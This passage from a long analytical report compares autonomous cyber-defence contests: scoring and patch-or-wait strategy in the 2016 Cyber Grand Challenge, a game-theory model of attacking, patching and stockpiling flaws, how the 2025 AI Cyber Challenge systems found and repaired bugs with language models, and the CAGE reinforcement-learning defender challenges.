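The two scores for doing nothing differ by 2,822 points because Shellphish and fuzyll calculated them differently. Shellphish counted a program as broken into from the first successful attack on any machine until the program left the game. fuzyll counted only the rounds in which an attack on some machine succeeded, which gives fewer lost rounds. fuzyll also assumed that an untouched program always had perfect availability. Shellphish's total is not a multiple of 100, so Shellphish must have used availability figures below 1 for at least some programs. A 1 per cent shortfall would lower the score by about 2,600 points, so either difference in method could explain most of the gap.

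Both methods use attacks that worked in the contest to infer what would have happened to an unpatched machine, so they could miss some attacks. A machine might have withheld an attack because every rival had already patched. Shellphish thought this probably did not happen often, because Mayhem patched only ten programs, so rivals usually had an unpatched machine to attack. fuzyll pointed out that a machine might also have launched an attack that failed against every patched rival but would have worked on an unpatched one. Running all the recorded attacks against the original programs would show whether this happened, but fuzyll did not have time to do it.

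Mayhem's breakdown provides a better check than either argument. From round 50 to the end, Mayhem did almost nothing, and its rivals could attack it freely. fuzyll's round-by-round figures for that period add up to 125,028 points for Mayhem and 125,300 for fuzyll's imaginary do-nothing machine. In rounds 71 to 94 the two scores are identical. The do-nothing score is therefore close to an observed result for the second half of the game, but it remains an estimate for the first. Withheld attacks are not much of a concern in the second half, because rivals always had an unpatched machine to use them on.

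In those last 46 rounds, the idle Mayhem outscored every machine except Xandra. Mechanical Phish captured 196 flags in roughly the same period and earned about 122,900 points, about 2,100 fewer than Mayhem. Mayhem's entire advantage over fuzyll's imaginary idle machine came from the first 50 rounds, when it earned almost 12,000 more points.

It would be a mistake to conclude that patching could not pay. fuzyll's totals imply 1,422 program-rounds, meaning one program in play for one round, and in 259 of them at least one machine suffered a break-in. Spread over 82 programs, that is just over three rounds each, more than the two needed to break even. A machine that patched every program once, with patches that blocked every attack and slowed nothing, would have scored up to 268,000 points without attacking anyone. That is 9,500 more than doing nothing. (Slightly less in practice, because no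 patch could take effect before a program's third round.)

So Shellphish's rule lost it points largely because its patches and its machine had faults. Mechanical Phish submitted some patches more than once, and others broke programs or slowed them down. In rounds 40 to 42, Mechanical Phish withdrew its patches after the referee's strange measurements and earned 3,808 points, while an idle machine would have earned 8,700.

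Patching only after a break-in would have been better still. The machine would have lost 400 points on each of the 20 programs, allowing for the round of the break-in, the round in which it submitted its patch, and the lost round after that. It would have finished with about 276,000 points, above Mayhem's winning score, again without attacking. But this assumes that the machine always notices a break-in, and the referee didn't report them. Xandra probably came closest. It ranked first in preventing break-ins and second in keeping its programs available, but only fourth in proving flaws in rivals' programs (Nguyen-Tuong, *Xandra*, 2018).

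fuzyll doesn't blame the scoring for the success of doing nothing. In the qualifying event, the organisers had tested every patched program against attacks they knew to work, and a machine that returned the flawed original scored zero. In the final, only rivals' attacks counted. An idle machine did well there because the others were still weak attackers, and fuzyll expected the problem to shrink as systems improved. That seems right, and it means the scores are poor evidence that defenders should generally wait. They show that waiting was a good choice against these six opponents, something that no machine could have known when the game began.

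### Turning a rival's move against it

All of these recalculations assume that the other machines would have behaved the same way. In the final, however, any attack risked a ricochet, in which the target copied the exploit and reused it, and any patch could help rivals build an attack.

Price and colleagues use an example with two teams to show the possible effect of a ricochet. If team A attacks and team B does nothing, A earns 400 points a round and B earns 100. If B ricochets the attack, by finding it in its traffic and sending it back, both earn 200. If A then patches its own copy, it returns to 400 after one lost round and B falls back to 100. This is why a team might patch after attacking, a strategy Shellphish had considered, assuming that opponents could quickly steal its attacks.

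Human players do copy attacks in this way. In *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*, a podcast from the company that built Mayhem, Alex Rebert, the captain of the Mayhem team, tells Vamosi that many of the attacks players use come from analysing what other teams send. At the human contest that followed the final, the traffic records supplied to the teams had sender and receiver swapped. The human players noticed and corrected this, but Mayhem could not interpret the data. Rebert spent much of a night fixing the problem, after which Mayhem found a few more crashes. The captain of PPP, the human team that won, also recalls copying Mayhem's patches when they looked good and seeing other teams do the same.

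Patch-based exploit generation probably mattered less in the machines' final. The machines seem to have examined each other's patches very little, and many of those patches were general hardening, which changes a program in many places and doesn't point to one flaw. An attack built from a patch would also have threatened only machines that had not patched yet, because the patch's author was already protected by the time the attack could run. Price and colleagues also looked for machines that had used a simpler method, exploiting a mistake that a patch had accidentally introduced, and found none.

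### A game with four moves

In *How Shall We Play a Game?* (presented in 2017), Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tried to calculate the best choice when each side expects the other to choose well too. The six authors included Brumley and members of Shellphish. ASU News' *Changing the game* (2019) reports that the paper beat 27 other nominations to win the US National Security Agency's competition for the best scientific cybersecurity paper.

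Earlier models had allowed each player a single decision. In one of them, a player who found a flaw either attacked with it or disclosed it, and the game ended. Under those rules, at least one player would always attack. In a second model, a player who intended to attack did best by attacking as early as possible. But that model assumed that each side knew whether and when the other had found the flaw, which real attackers keep secret.

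Bao and colleagues instead modelled a game of many rounds between two players whose computers share one flaw. A player who doesn't know about the flaw can take no action. A player who does know can attack, patch, or stockpile, which means keeping the flaw secret for later use. Patching publishes the fix to both players, who can then only attack or take no action. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains the other loses. It is also a partially observable stochastic game, which means that neither player can tell whether the other knows about the flaw, and chance partly determines how the game develops.

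Five quantities describe each player. In the example where neither side attacks, Bao and colleagues gave them these values:

| Quantity | What it means | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Chance of finding the flaw in a given round | 80% | 1% |
| Value of attacking | Points gained per round by attacking an unpatched opponent | 2 | 20 |
| Ricochet | Chance of capturing and reusing an attack received in the previous round | 20% | 90% |
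| Patching speed | Rounds needed to patch all of one's own computers | 10 | 10 |
| Patch-based exploit generation | Rounds needed to build an attack from a published patch | 20 | 20 |

Patching takes several rounds because each player represents something like a government or a large company with thousands of computers. An attack on a partly patched player gains less than one on an unpatched player. The table gives ten rounds for player 1's patching because that fits the paper's explanation. The paper's printed formula cannot be right, because it makes the share of unpatched computers negative after two rounds.

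Bao and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player can do better by changing only their own. Hidden information normally makes this very hard, because each player has to guess what the other believes, what the other believes about those beliefs, and so on without end. Bao and colleagues avoided the problem by making all five quantities public, so that both players can calculate the same probabilities. If player 2 has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw in each round, for example, both know that there is a chance of about 10 per cent that player 2 has found it independently after ten rounds. Their program could then work backwards from the last round to find the best moves, which took only seconds for games of up to 50 rounds.

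In every version of the game, once one player has published a patch, the other should attack as soon as it can and continue until the first has finished patching. The victim already knows about the flaw, so the attack doesn't have the usual disadvantage of revealing it.

In the first example, player 1's best plan is to publish a patch, spend two rounds securing its own computers, and then attack player 2, which is still only partly patched. The players are equally likely to find the flaw, but player 1 has 20 times as much to lose from an exchange of attacks and can patch much faster. Disclosing a flaw can therefore be a step towards attacking. Neither earlier model allowed for this plan, since both ended the game after one action.

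### When neither side attacks

With the values in the table, both players patch as soon as they know about the flaw, and neither attacks. Player 1 nearly always finds it first. If it attacked, it would gain 2 points a round, but there is a 90 per cent chance that player 2 would capture the attack and return it, and player 1 would then lose 20 points a round. Stockpiling gains no points and leaves the risk that player 2 will discover the flaw on its own, which patching removes. Player 2 needs 20 rounds to turn the patch into an attack, and player 1 finishes patching long before that.

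Bao and colleagues explain this result only from player 1's side. It is less obvious why player 2 should patch if it finds the flaw first, since it could gain 20 points a round and would lose only 2 to a ricochet. Player 2 would rarely find it first, because player 1 has a 99 per cent chance of finding the flaw within three rounds. Still, the peace seems to depend mainly on one player finding flaws quickly and having much more to lose.

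The analysis then changed one condition at a time. With the chance of a ricochet set to zero for both players, each attacks as soon as it finds the flaw and continues until the game ends. Player 2 can no longer learn anything from player 1's attacks, so player 1 gains from attacking at no extra risk.

The paper's explanation is incomplete here because it shows that attacking beats stockpiling and inaction but does not compare attacking with patching. After ten rounds, there is a roughly 10 per cent chance that player 2 has found the flaw independently. Player 1 loses about 2 points a round on average from this risk, as much as it gains from its own attacks. In a long game, player 1 might do better to stop and patch. The first part of the result still looks sound, since player 1 has good reason to begin attacking when there is no threat of a ricochet.

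In the other variation, ricochet remains possible but player 2 needs 20 rounds to patch instead of ten. Player 1 now attacks because it finishes patching while player 2 is still partly exposed, and after that a captured attack can no longer hurt it. Bao and colleagues conclude that to deter an opponent, a player must be able both to return attacks and to patch quickly.

The paper also varies the length of the game in its first example. In a game of three or more rounds, player 1 publishes its patch in round 1 and attacks from round 3, once its own computers are safe. In a two-round game it attacks in round 2, because there is no later round in which it could suffer for attacking. The paper concludes that players are more aggressive in shorter games. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence is a single example, and in the one-round version of that example player 1 only patches, while player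 2 attacks.

### Strategic-Shellphish

Bao and colleagues applied the model to the 2016 final by replacing Mechanical Phish's decisions with those of their own program, and called the result Strategic-Shellphish. Mechanical Phish suited this purpose because it had used its attacks as soon as it had them, so the record shows fairly well what it could do at each point.

In one test, Strategic-Shellphish estimated the players' abilities from the first 80 rounds, then made decisions for the rest of the game, which involved 11 programs. It improved the score on five and matched it on six, raising the total from 38,599 points to 40,733, more than any real machine scored on those programs. Part of the gain came from withdrawing patches. After a patch had been in use for a round, Strategic-Shellphish could compare the exact loss of availability it caused with the expected loss from attacks.

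In the other test, the program learned from only the first 15 rounds and then played the whole game. It scored 268,543 points, about 14,000 more than Mechanical Phish had earned. It would have come second, 1,499 points behind Mayhem.

That is only about 1,500 points better than Shellphish's estimate for never patching, and nearly 3,000 points worse than its estimate for patching after attacking. The comparison is rough, because the calculations used different methods and Shellphish chose its rules after seeing the results. Even so, a machine could have achieved most of the improvement just by leaving its programs unpatched.

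The test also left out much of what makes the model interesting. The final was not zero-sum, since a patch could cost one machine 200 points without giving anyone else a point. To cope with this, Strategic-Shellphish considered only the current round, which removed the planning ahead that had produced the strategy of publishing first and attacking later. The test also treated the six rivals as a single opponent, so no rival could turn a captured attack on another. The rivals in the replay repeated their 2016 actions whatever Strategic-Shellphish did, so the score shows only how it would have done against opponents that didn't react to it.

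Other simplifications affect the equilibria themselves. The model assumes that a player who knows of a flaw can exploit it, but Mechanical Phish often found a crash that it could not turn into an attack. The model also handles one flaw at a time, so a player never has to choose between building an attack and writing a patch for lack of computing power. The paper leaves for later work how much the results change when the five quantities are slightly wrong.

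In a real conflict, players would have to guess those quantities, and an opponent could try to mislead them. Bao and colleagues give the example of a player who never attacks anyone in order to seem unable to write exploits, but they leave such deception out of their model. A rival watching Mayhem after round 50 would have faced this problem, since a machine that has broken down looks much the same from outside as one that is saving its attacks.

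## The AI Cyber Challenge, 2023–2025: machines that raced but did not fight

In the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA's second contest, machines only had to find and fix flaws in the software they were given. They could not attack each other, so they gained nothing by stockpiling flaws and did not risk helping an opponent by patching them. The contest therefore removed most of the choices that Bao and colleagues had modelled.

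### Real software, and patches that a maintainer might accept

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 cut them to seven. The scored round of the final opened in late June 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks, which the organisers built from 24 open-source projects. The smallest project, libexif, has about 16,000 lines of code, and the largest, Wireshark, has 4.9 million. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws by hand so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data.

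Unlike the 2016 machines, these systems received source code, which language models can read. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial language models. In 16 tasks, called full scans, a system had 12 hours to search an entire project. In the other 32, called delta scans, it had six hours to find flaws that one change to the code had introduced or exposed. Eight of the delta scans contained no planted flaw.

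Every scored task came with at least one harness, a small program that passes an input to part of the software. A flaw counted only if an input sent through a harness caused a crash. Engineers normally have to write harnesses themselves, so the contest did not test that part of the job.

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) banned "Superman defenses", meaning unrealistic patches that hide a flaw instead of fixing it. In the guide's example, a team could not fix a program that releases the same memory twice by deleting every instruction that releases memory. Much of the generic hardening that worked in 2016 would probably have broken this rule. Teams also faced disqualification for tampering with the contest's computers or using a competitor's resources.

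### How a task earned points

A system could hand in four kinds of work:

| Submission | What it contains | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that reliably crashes the program | 2, falling to 1 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that removes a flaw and passes the project's tests | 6, falling to 3 |
| Report assessment | A verdict on whether a warning from a code-scanning tool is correct | 1, falling to 0.5 |
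| Bundle | A claim that a proof, a patch or a warning concern the same flaw | Up to 7, or down to −7 if wrong |

The first three lose value as the deadline approaches. DARPA multiplied their points by this factor:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

A bundle that links a proof to a patch earns half of what the two are worth, plus up to 3 points for a correct link to one of the warnings. The score for the whole task is then:

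task score = accuracy multiplier × (proofs + patches + report assessments + bundles)

The multiplier is 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of a system's submissions on that task that were accurate. A system loses almost nothing if nine in ten of its submissions are accurate, 6 per cent if half are, and 32 per cent if a quarter are.

Suppose a system proves that a flaw exists an hour and a half into a six-hour task and submits a patch at three hours. The proof earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points and the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5. Bundling them adds half their sum, about 3.1 points, for a total of about 9.4.

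### One team's proof could void another team's patch

A team could affect a rival's score only through its proofs, which were used to test other teams' patches. After a task closed, the organisers pooled the valid proofs from all seven systems, added their own, and grouped them by the flaw each one triggered. A patch counted as fixing a flaw only if it stopped every crash in that flaw's group. In DARPA's worked example, one flaw has five proofs: one from team A, two from team B, one from team D and one from the task's author. Team A's patch has to stop all five, although team A has seen only its own.

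In the six-hour example above, a rival's proof that defeated the patch would remove the 4.5 points for the patch and most of the bundle bonus, leaving at most 2.6 of the 9.4 points. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a preview by the security company that came second, notes that proofs could bypass other teams' patches and reduce their accuracy. The company's earlier *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025) explains that the rule is meant to reward patches that fix the root cause over ones that filter out a particular input.

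This was the closest the contest came to an exchange between opponents, but the systems still could not respond to each other. Unlike in the consensus evaluation of 2016, no system saw another's patches or proofs, and the organisers compared them only after the deadline.

A team could still have tried to hurt its rivals blindly by having its system submit many different proofs of the same flaw. Extra proofs did not lower the system's accuracy, but the last one submitted set the time factor. A delay could therefore lower the system's score by up to 1 point on the proof and half a point on a bundle, while each rival whose patch failed could lose up to 9. No team seems to have attempted this, since all seven systems were designed to filter out their own duplicate proofs. One system, Lacrosse, did it by accident when it broke down and produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Under the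 rules, every rival's patch for that flaw had to stop all the valid ones. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many patches in the final failed because of a rival's proof.

### From a code change to a patch

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won with a system called Atlantis. Zhang and colleagues examined each team's submitted code, so readers can follow Atlantis through a delta scan.

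Atlantis starts several searches at once. Language models read the harness, work out what kind of input it expects, and write sample inputs or short scripts that generate them. Atlantis adds samples the team collected from public sources before the contest. Several fuzzers then alter these inputs and share any that reach new code, while symbolic execution runs in parallel.

Meanwhile, other components use language models and a code-scanning tool to look for suspicious places in and around the changed code, and keep those that an input could reach. One agent tries to build an input that reaches the suspicious line. A second agent, which can inspect the running program with a debugger, tries to turn that input into one that triggers the flaw. If they fail, their attempts go to the fuzzers as starting points, because an input that nearly works may need only a small random change.

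When an input crashes the program, Atlantis compares the list of functions that were running with the lists from earlier crashes. If the crash looks new, Atlantis submits the proof immediately.

Eight patching agents with different designs do the repairs, and two of them are general coding tools that anyone can download. Team Atlanta had also trained a small version of Meta's Llama model to choose which parts of the code an agent should see. An agent looks for the cause of the crash and writes a change. Atlantis then checks that the program still compiles, that the proof no longer crashes it, and that the project's own tests pass. A language model also judges whether the change addresses the cause. Atlantis stops searching once a patch passes.

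Before submitting a patch, Atlantis runs it against every proof it has found, since one flaw can produce several different crashes. If an existing patch stops a new crash, Atlantis doesn't write another. Finally, it submits the patch and bundles it with the proof.

Atlantis allowed 30 minutes to repair each flaw because it might have dozens to repair at once. For one flaw in Wireshark, compiling the program took most of that time, and Atlantis submitted no patch. One of its agents repaired it in later tests without the time limit.

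### Patches without a proof

Some flaws are easy to recognise in the code but hard to trigger, so a system might be able to write a patch without a proof. The semifinal rules did not allow this, but in the final a patch could earn full points on its own, and the teams had to decide how far to trust their systems' judgement.

Four systems never tried to write one. Theori's RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and went ahead only if enough of its patches with proofs had succeeded. FuzzingBrain, built mainly by a team at Texas A&M University, waited until half the time had passed. Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline. This table compares their results, using Zhang and colleagues' figures:

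| System (team) | Final score | Patches without a proof | Patches accepted / counted | Points lost to inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta) | 392.8 | Never | 31 / 37 | 0.4 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits) | 219.4 | Never | 19 / 24 | 0.6 |
| RoboDuck (Theori) | 210.7 | After 45 minutes, with conditions | 20 / 63 | 16.3 |
| FuzzingBrain | 153.7 | After half the time | 14 / 60 | 13.5 |
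| Artiphishell (Shellphish) | 135.9 | Never | 11 / 11 | 0.1 |
| BugBuster (42-b3yond-6ug) | 105.0 | Never | 3 / 4 | 0.3 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Last 30 minutes | 1 / 3 | 1.1 |

The three systems that wrote patches without proofs had the three lowest acceptance rates. The resulting penalty moved Theori from second place, which paid $3 million, to third, which paid $1.5 million. Theori would have had 227 points without the penalty, against 220 for Trail of Bits, but finished 8.7 points behind.

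The scoring formula suggests that the missing proofs were not to blame. Suppose a system had earned 12 points by immediately submitting a correct proof, patch and bundle. A wrong extra patch would lower its score by 0.4 per cent, or about 0.05 points, while a correct one submitted halfway through the task would add 4.5 points. Even a 2 per cent chance of being correct would therefore make the extra patch worth submitting. Twenty wrong patches on the same task, however, would cut the 12 points to about 5.

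Theori and FuzzingBrain seem to have lost their points in this second way. Most of their bad submissions came in bursts on one or two tasks, probably because they generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates. The teams were therefore more cautious about individual patches than the scoring required, and limiting the total number of patches per task would have protected them better.

Shellphish's 2016 machine had patched nearly everything, but its new entry, Artiphishell, was much more cautious. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes and held its patches back for at least an hour. All 11 patches that counted were accepted, but Artiphishell came fifth, partly because of technical faults.

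### What the seven systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems analysed more than 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43.

DARPA gives these results as 86 per cent found and 68 per cent patched, while the figures at the event were 77 and 61 per cent. The counts of 54 and 43 did not change. DARPA first said that there were 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63:

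| | Out of 70 | Out of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Found: 54 | 77% | 86% |
| Patched: 43 | 61% | 68% |

The 68 per cent is a share of all the planted flaws, although one sentence in the corrected announcement still describes it as a share of the flaws the systems identified. The systems patched 80 per cent of the 54 planted flaws they found.

No single system found close to 86 per cent of the planted flaws. Atlantis had the most accepted proofs, 43, but some were for flaws that nobody had planted, so it found at most about two thirds of the 63.

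In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 37 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 25 per cent. They had clearly improved by the final, but the rules had also made scoring easier. In the semifinal, a system had to prove a flaw before it could get credit for fixing it. It also had to adapt to each project separately, whereas the final used the standard format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service for open-source software.

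The systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. As in 2016, these are the best evidence of real discovery. DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C code and 12 in Java, along with 11 patches. The projects' maintainers had independently found and fixed one of the flaws. Zhang and colleagues, working later from the contest's database, count 25 such flaws and 12 patches. The totals may differ because DARPA and Zhang's team sorted crashes into separate flaws differently.

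DARPA also puts the average cost at about $152 per competition task, which is hard to reconcile with the teams' spending. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the seven teams spent about $355,500 on computing and language models, or roughly $1,000 per task per team and about $3,600 per accepted patch. DARPA's announcement doesn't explain how the $152 was calculated, so it is a poor guide to what a repair would cost someone else.

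### Why the scores differed

Team Atlanta wrote that its first reaction to winning was relief, because the contest had demanded "extreme engineering reliability alongside novel approaches". Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that stability explains most of the gap between the scores.

Buttercup and RoboDuck were competitive at first, but their scores stopped rising after the third and fourth of the final's seven phases. The most likely cause was a Wireshark task whose 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each once compiled, or about a terabyte in total, enough to fill a system's disks. Lacrosse's main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered. BugBuster had 41 accepted proofs to Atlantis's 43, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches left it with 14 points for patching to Atlantis's 171. Shellphish set its language-model budget incorrectly and spent only $2,900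 of the $50,000. Even Atlantis did nothing on any of the tasks built from poi, a Java library, while still reporting that it was running.

Mayhem had gone on earning points after its breakdown in 2016, but a system that stopped in 2025 earned nothing more.

To separate ability from reliability, Zhang and colleagues tried some basic methods on each planted flaw in the laboratory. Fuzzing alone found 34 of the 63. A simple patching agent fixed 31, and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code fixed 33. The researchers estimate that a system that applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Many of them belong to Team Atlanta, which benefits if the results are attributed to reliability, and the simple patching agent came from Atlantis. But the organisers also co-wrote the paper, and the breakdowns are visible in the scores over time.

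Language models extended what the systems could find. Fuzzing alone found 30 of the 40 planted flaws in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow strict formats. The contest systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing alone missed, 15 of them in delta scans, where the code change gives a clue. In some cases an input had to survive decompression or a change of encoding before it reached the flaw. Random alterations usually ruin such an input, but a model can read the code and write a script that builds a valid one. The systems failed on longer chains of these steps, and all of them missed a flaw in curl that lay behind both encryption and a further layer of encoding.

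### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

A patch can stop a crash and pass the project's tests without being a good repair. When two experts read the laboratory patches that had passed all the automatic checks, they rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38 per cent) and 26 of the simple agent's 57 (46 per cent).

Some of these patches hid the symptom without correcting the mistake. A common fix for an endless loop, for example, was to stop it after a fixed number of rounds. Other patches changed what the program did. One flaw let a malicious archive write files outside the folder where the user was unpacking it. The patch blocked this but also rewrote harmless links inside archives, and the project's tests missed the change. Tests also missed a patch that made an image library produce the wrong colours along the edges of pictures.

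The better contest systems did well by comparison. The organisers rejected 16 per cent of Atlantis's counted patches and 21 per cent of Buttercup's. The comparison is rough because the contest could also reject a patch for duplicating another. The more accurate systems generally ran extra checks, such as testing each patch against several proofs or fuzzing the patched program. Trail of Bits (2025) credits its result to accurately matching proofs with correct patches.

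The laboratory tests used models from 2025. Zhang and colleagues add that newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, have since shown striking results in finding and repairing bugs, so the error rates are probably out of date. Checking patches will probably remain difficult for longer, because a better model doesn't improve a project's tests.

### What became of the systems

The rules required every finalist to publish its system. DARPA and its partner, the health research agency ARPA-H, added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrated their technology into critical software. More than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems were still largely unusable outside their original teams. The organisers had shut down the cloud environment the systems were built for. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage.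 Three other teams had released versions that run on a single computer, and Shellphish had published instructions for running its system on one, but nobody could easily combine one team's bug finder with another's patcher.

Chin and colleagues, mostly from the Georgia Tech side of Team Atlanta, built a common platform for such systems and moved Atlantis onto it. On that platform, Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight open-source projects. This shows that the winning methods work outside the contest, though on a small scale.

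Researchers have also reused the contest's tasks. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) uses them to build a public ranking of language models, and *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) uses the Java delta scans to compare patching system designs.

The need for finished patches has grown. Chin and colleagues report that the curl project closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed its reviewers. A report with a working proof of the flaw and a tested patch would give volunteers much less to check.

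### Repair without an attacker

The 2025 final is far better evidence than the 2016 one that machines can repair real software quickly and without help. But the 45 minutes cover only the time until the patch leaves the system, not the time a maintainer takes to review and release it or users take to install it. During that time, an attacker could use patch-based exploit generation against anyone who has not updated, and nobody in the AI Cyber Challenge played that role.

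The only substitute for an opponent was the time factor, which reduced the value of a patch by half over six or twelve hours, whether or not anyone else had found the flaw. A machine that did nothing would have scored zero, whereas in 2016 it would have come third. The later contest therefore has no bearing on when a defender should patch and when it should wait, and its scores would have been almost the same if each system had competed alone in a different week. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future contest could let the systems attack each other's patches.

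## The CAGE challenges: trained defenders against scripted attackers

Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge, the CAGE challenges include an attacker, though it follows a fixed script. Entrants submit a blue agent to defend a simulated network, and the agent loses points both for leaving an intruder in place and for disrupting its own network.

CAGE stands for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation. A gym is a simulator in which programs train. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) runs the contests, and its members are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues describe the fourth challenge in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025). They come from all five countries and include staff of the US National Security Agency and of Cybermonic, a company that also entered the contest.

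### One turn in the simulator

All four challenges run on CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, which Australia's defence science agency wrote. Its simulation records each machine's operating system, services and intruders, and uses fixed rules and probabilities to decide whether an action succeeds, so no real software is attacked.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), written by the organisers of the second challenge, describes its network, which supports a factory. The network has 13 machines in three subnets, which are sections with firewalls between them. The first subnet holds user machines, the second holds enterprise servers, and the third holds the operational server that keeps the factory running, along with three less important machines. The red agent starts with full control of one user machine, which the defender can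 never clean. To take another machine, the agent has to find it, identify the services it runs, exploit one of them, and then raise its own access, usually limited at first, to full control. From the operational server, the agent can disrupt the factory.

The red agent follows one of three scripts. B-line has the network layout from the start and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander works without the layout, trying to take over each subnet completely before moving on. Sleep does nothing, which tests whether a defender can tell that nobody is attacking.

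At the end of each turn, the blue agent receives four bits of information about each machine, which show any scan, any exploit and any attempt to remove an intruder. The developer guide to the Alan Turing Institute's *CybORG++*, a corrected version of the simulator, puts the chance of detecting most exploits at 95 per cent. The blue agent then chooses one action:

| Action | Effect | Charge |
|---|---|---|
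| Sleep | Nothing | 0 |
| Monitor | Looks over the whole network | 0 |
| Analyse | Establishes for certain whether a given machine has an intruder | 0 |
| Remove | Ejects an intruder that has only limited access | 0 |
| Restore | Wipes a machine and returns it to a known good state | 1 point |
| Decoy | Sets up a fake service on a machine; attacks on it fail | 0 |

The defender can place eight kinds of decoy and take three other actions that need a target. Each of these 11 actions can target any of 13 machines, which gives 143 options. Monitor and Sleep, which need no target, bring the total to 145.

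Both sides choose their actions at the same time, knowing only how things stood at the end of the previous turn. Suppose the red agent exploits a server in turn 20 and tries to gain full control in turn 21, which is the earliest the blue agent can respond. Under the guide's rules for simultaneous actions, Restore stops that attempt but Remove does not, so Remove is too late against an attacker that raises its access immediately. A decoy must be in place before the turn of the exploit, because an exploit succeeds against a decoy set up in the same turn.

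### The price of a false alarm

Put together, the charges described in the first section give this score for a turn:

points = −0.1 × (ordinary machines red controls − 1) − (servers red controls) − (machines restored) − 10 × (1 if red is disrupting the operational server, otherwise 0)

The −1 in the first bracket excludes the machine where the red agent starts. If the red agent controls that machine, two other user machines and one enterprise server, the blue agent loses 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 points that turn. If the red agent also controls and disrupts the operational server, the blue agent loses another 11 points, for a total of 12.2. The disruption penalty recurs every turn until the blue agent restores the server.

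A defender loses 1 point for restoring a healthy machine and gains nothing, much as patching an untouched program wasted a round in 2016. It loses 220 points if it lets an intruder disrupt the operational server for 20 turns.

A defender often cannot tell whether an alert is real. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues' *Beyond CAGE* (2022) describes the second challenge as including an agent that imitates ordinary users and sets off false alarms. Suppose an alert is real with probability p, and the blue agent loses c points for each turn an intruder stays on that machine. If the agent restores the machine immediately, it loses 1 point whether or not the alert is real. If it analyses first and restores only when it finds an intruder, it loses nothing on a false alarm, but on a real one it loses c points for the extra turn and 1 for the restoration. Its average loss is then p × (c + 1), so analysing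 first is better if p is below 1 / (c + 1).

| Machine | Cost of an intruder per turn | Analyse first if the share of real alerts is below |
|---|---|---|
| User machine | 0.1 | 91% |
| Enterprise server | 1 | 50% |
| Operational server, with disruption | 11 | 8% |

The blue agent should therefore nearly always check a user machine before wiping it, but it should wipe the operational server immediately, even if 11 out of 12 alerts are false. The calculation leaves out the chance that the intruder spreads during the extra turn, which would favour wiping, and the other work the blue agent could do with its turns. It also takes the charges as given. If wiping the server meant losing a day's production, the operator would set a charge much higher than 1, and the best policy would be more cautious about wiping.

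The best entries did learn to tolerate quiet periods. Almost all of them scored exactly zero against Sleep, so they never restored a machine. They may still have taken other actions, since analysing, removing and placing decoys carry no scoring penalty. Killing processes on a healthy machine would annoy its user, though.

### Four challenges

Each challenge except the third used the same kind of office or factory network, and the organisers gradually gave the defenders more to manage. TTCP wrote the rules for the fourth challenge.

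| Challenge | Open to entries | Network | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | August 2021 to February 2022 | Small enterprise network | One agent |
| 2 | April to July 2022 | Small enterprise network | One agent, with many more actions, including a range of decoys |
| 3 | September 2022 to February 2023 | Temporary radio network formed by drones | Several agents |
| 4 | February to May 2024 | Military base and linked networks, different in each game | Five agents that share one score |

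In the first two challenges, one program watched the whole network. The third involved a drone swarm, which has no central point from which to watch everything, so several programs had to defend it together. The fourth returned to an enterprise network but still used several defenders, each responsible for its own part, with little bandwidth for messages between them.

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge* page names a team called Mindrake as winner of the first contest and CardiffUni as winner of the second.

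### What won the second challenge

Kiely and colleagues received 18 entries for the second challenge. They ran the agents in games of 30, 50 and 100 turns, with 1,000 games for each combination of attacker and game length. They write that they evaluated 16 entries, but they report results for 17. The eighteenth, a tree search that looked ahead through possible moves without a neural network, was too slow to complete the evaluation and scored lowest in the few games it played.

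The entries therefore contain no proper contest between learning and hand-written rules. All 17 scored agents used deep reinforcement learning, most of them with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard training method. Two of the first four also included some hand-written rules. These are average points in 100-turn games, taken from the middle of the ranges that Kiely and colleagues published:

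| Agent | Method | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Specialists with a selector, plus rules | −13.8 | −16.6 |
| 2 | Voting among groups of agents | −11.4 | −19.4 |
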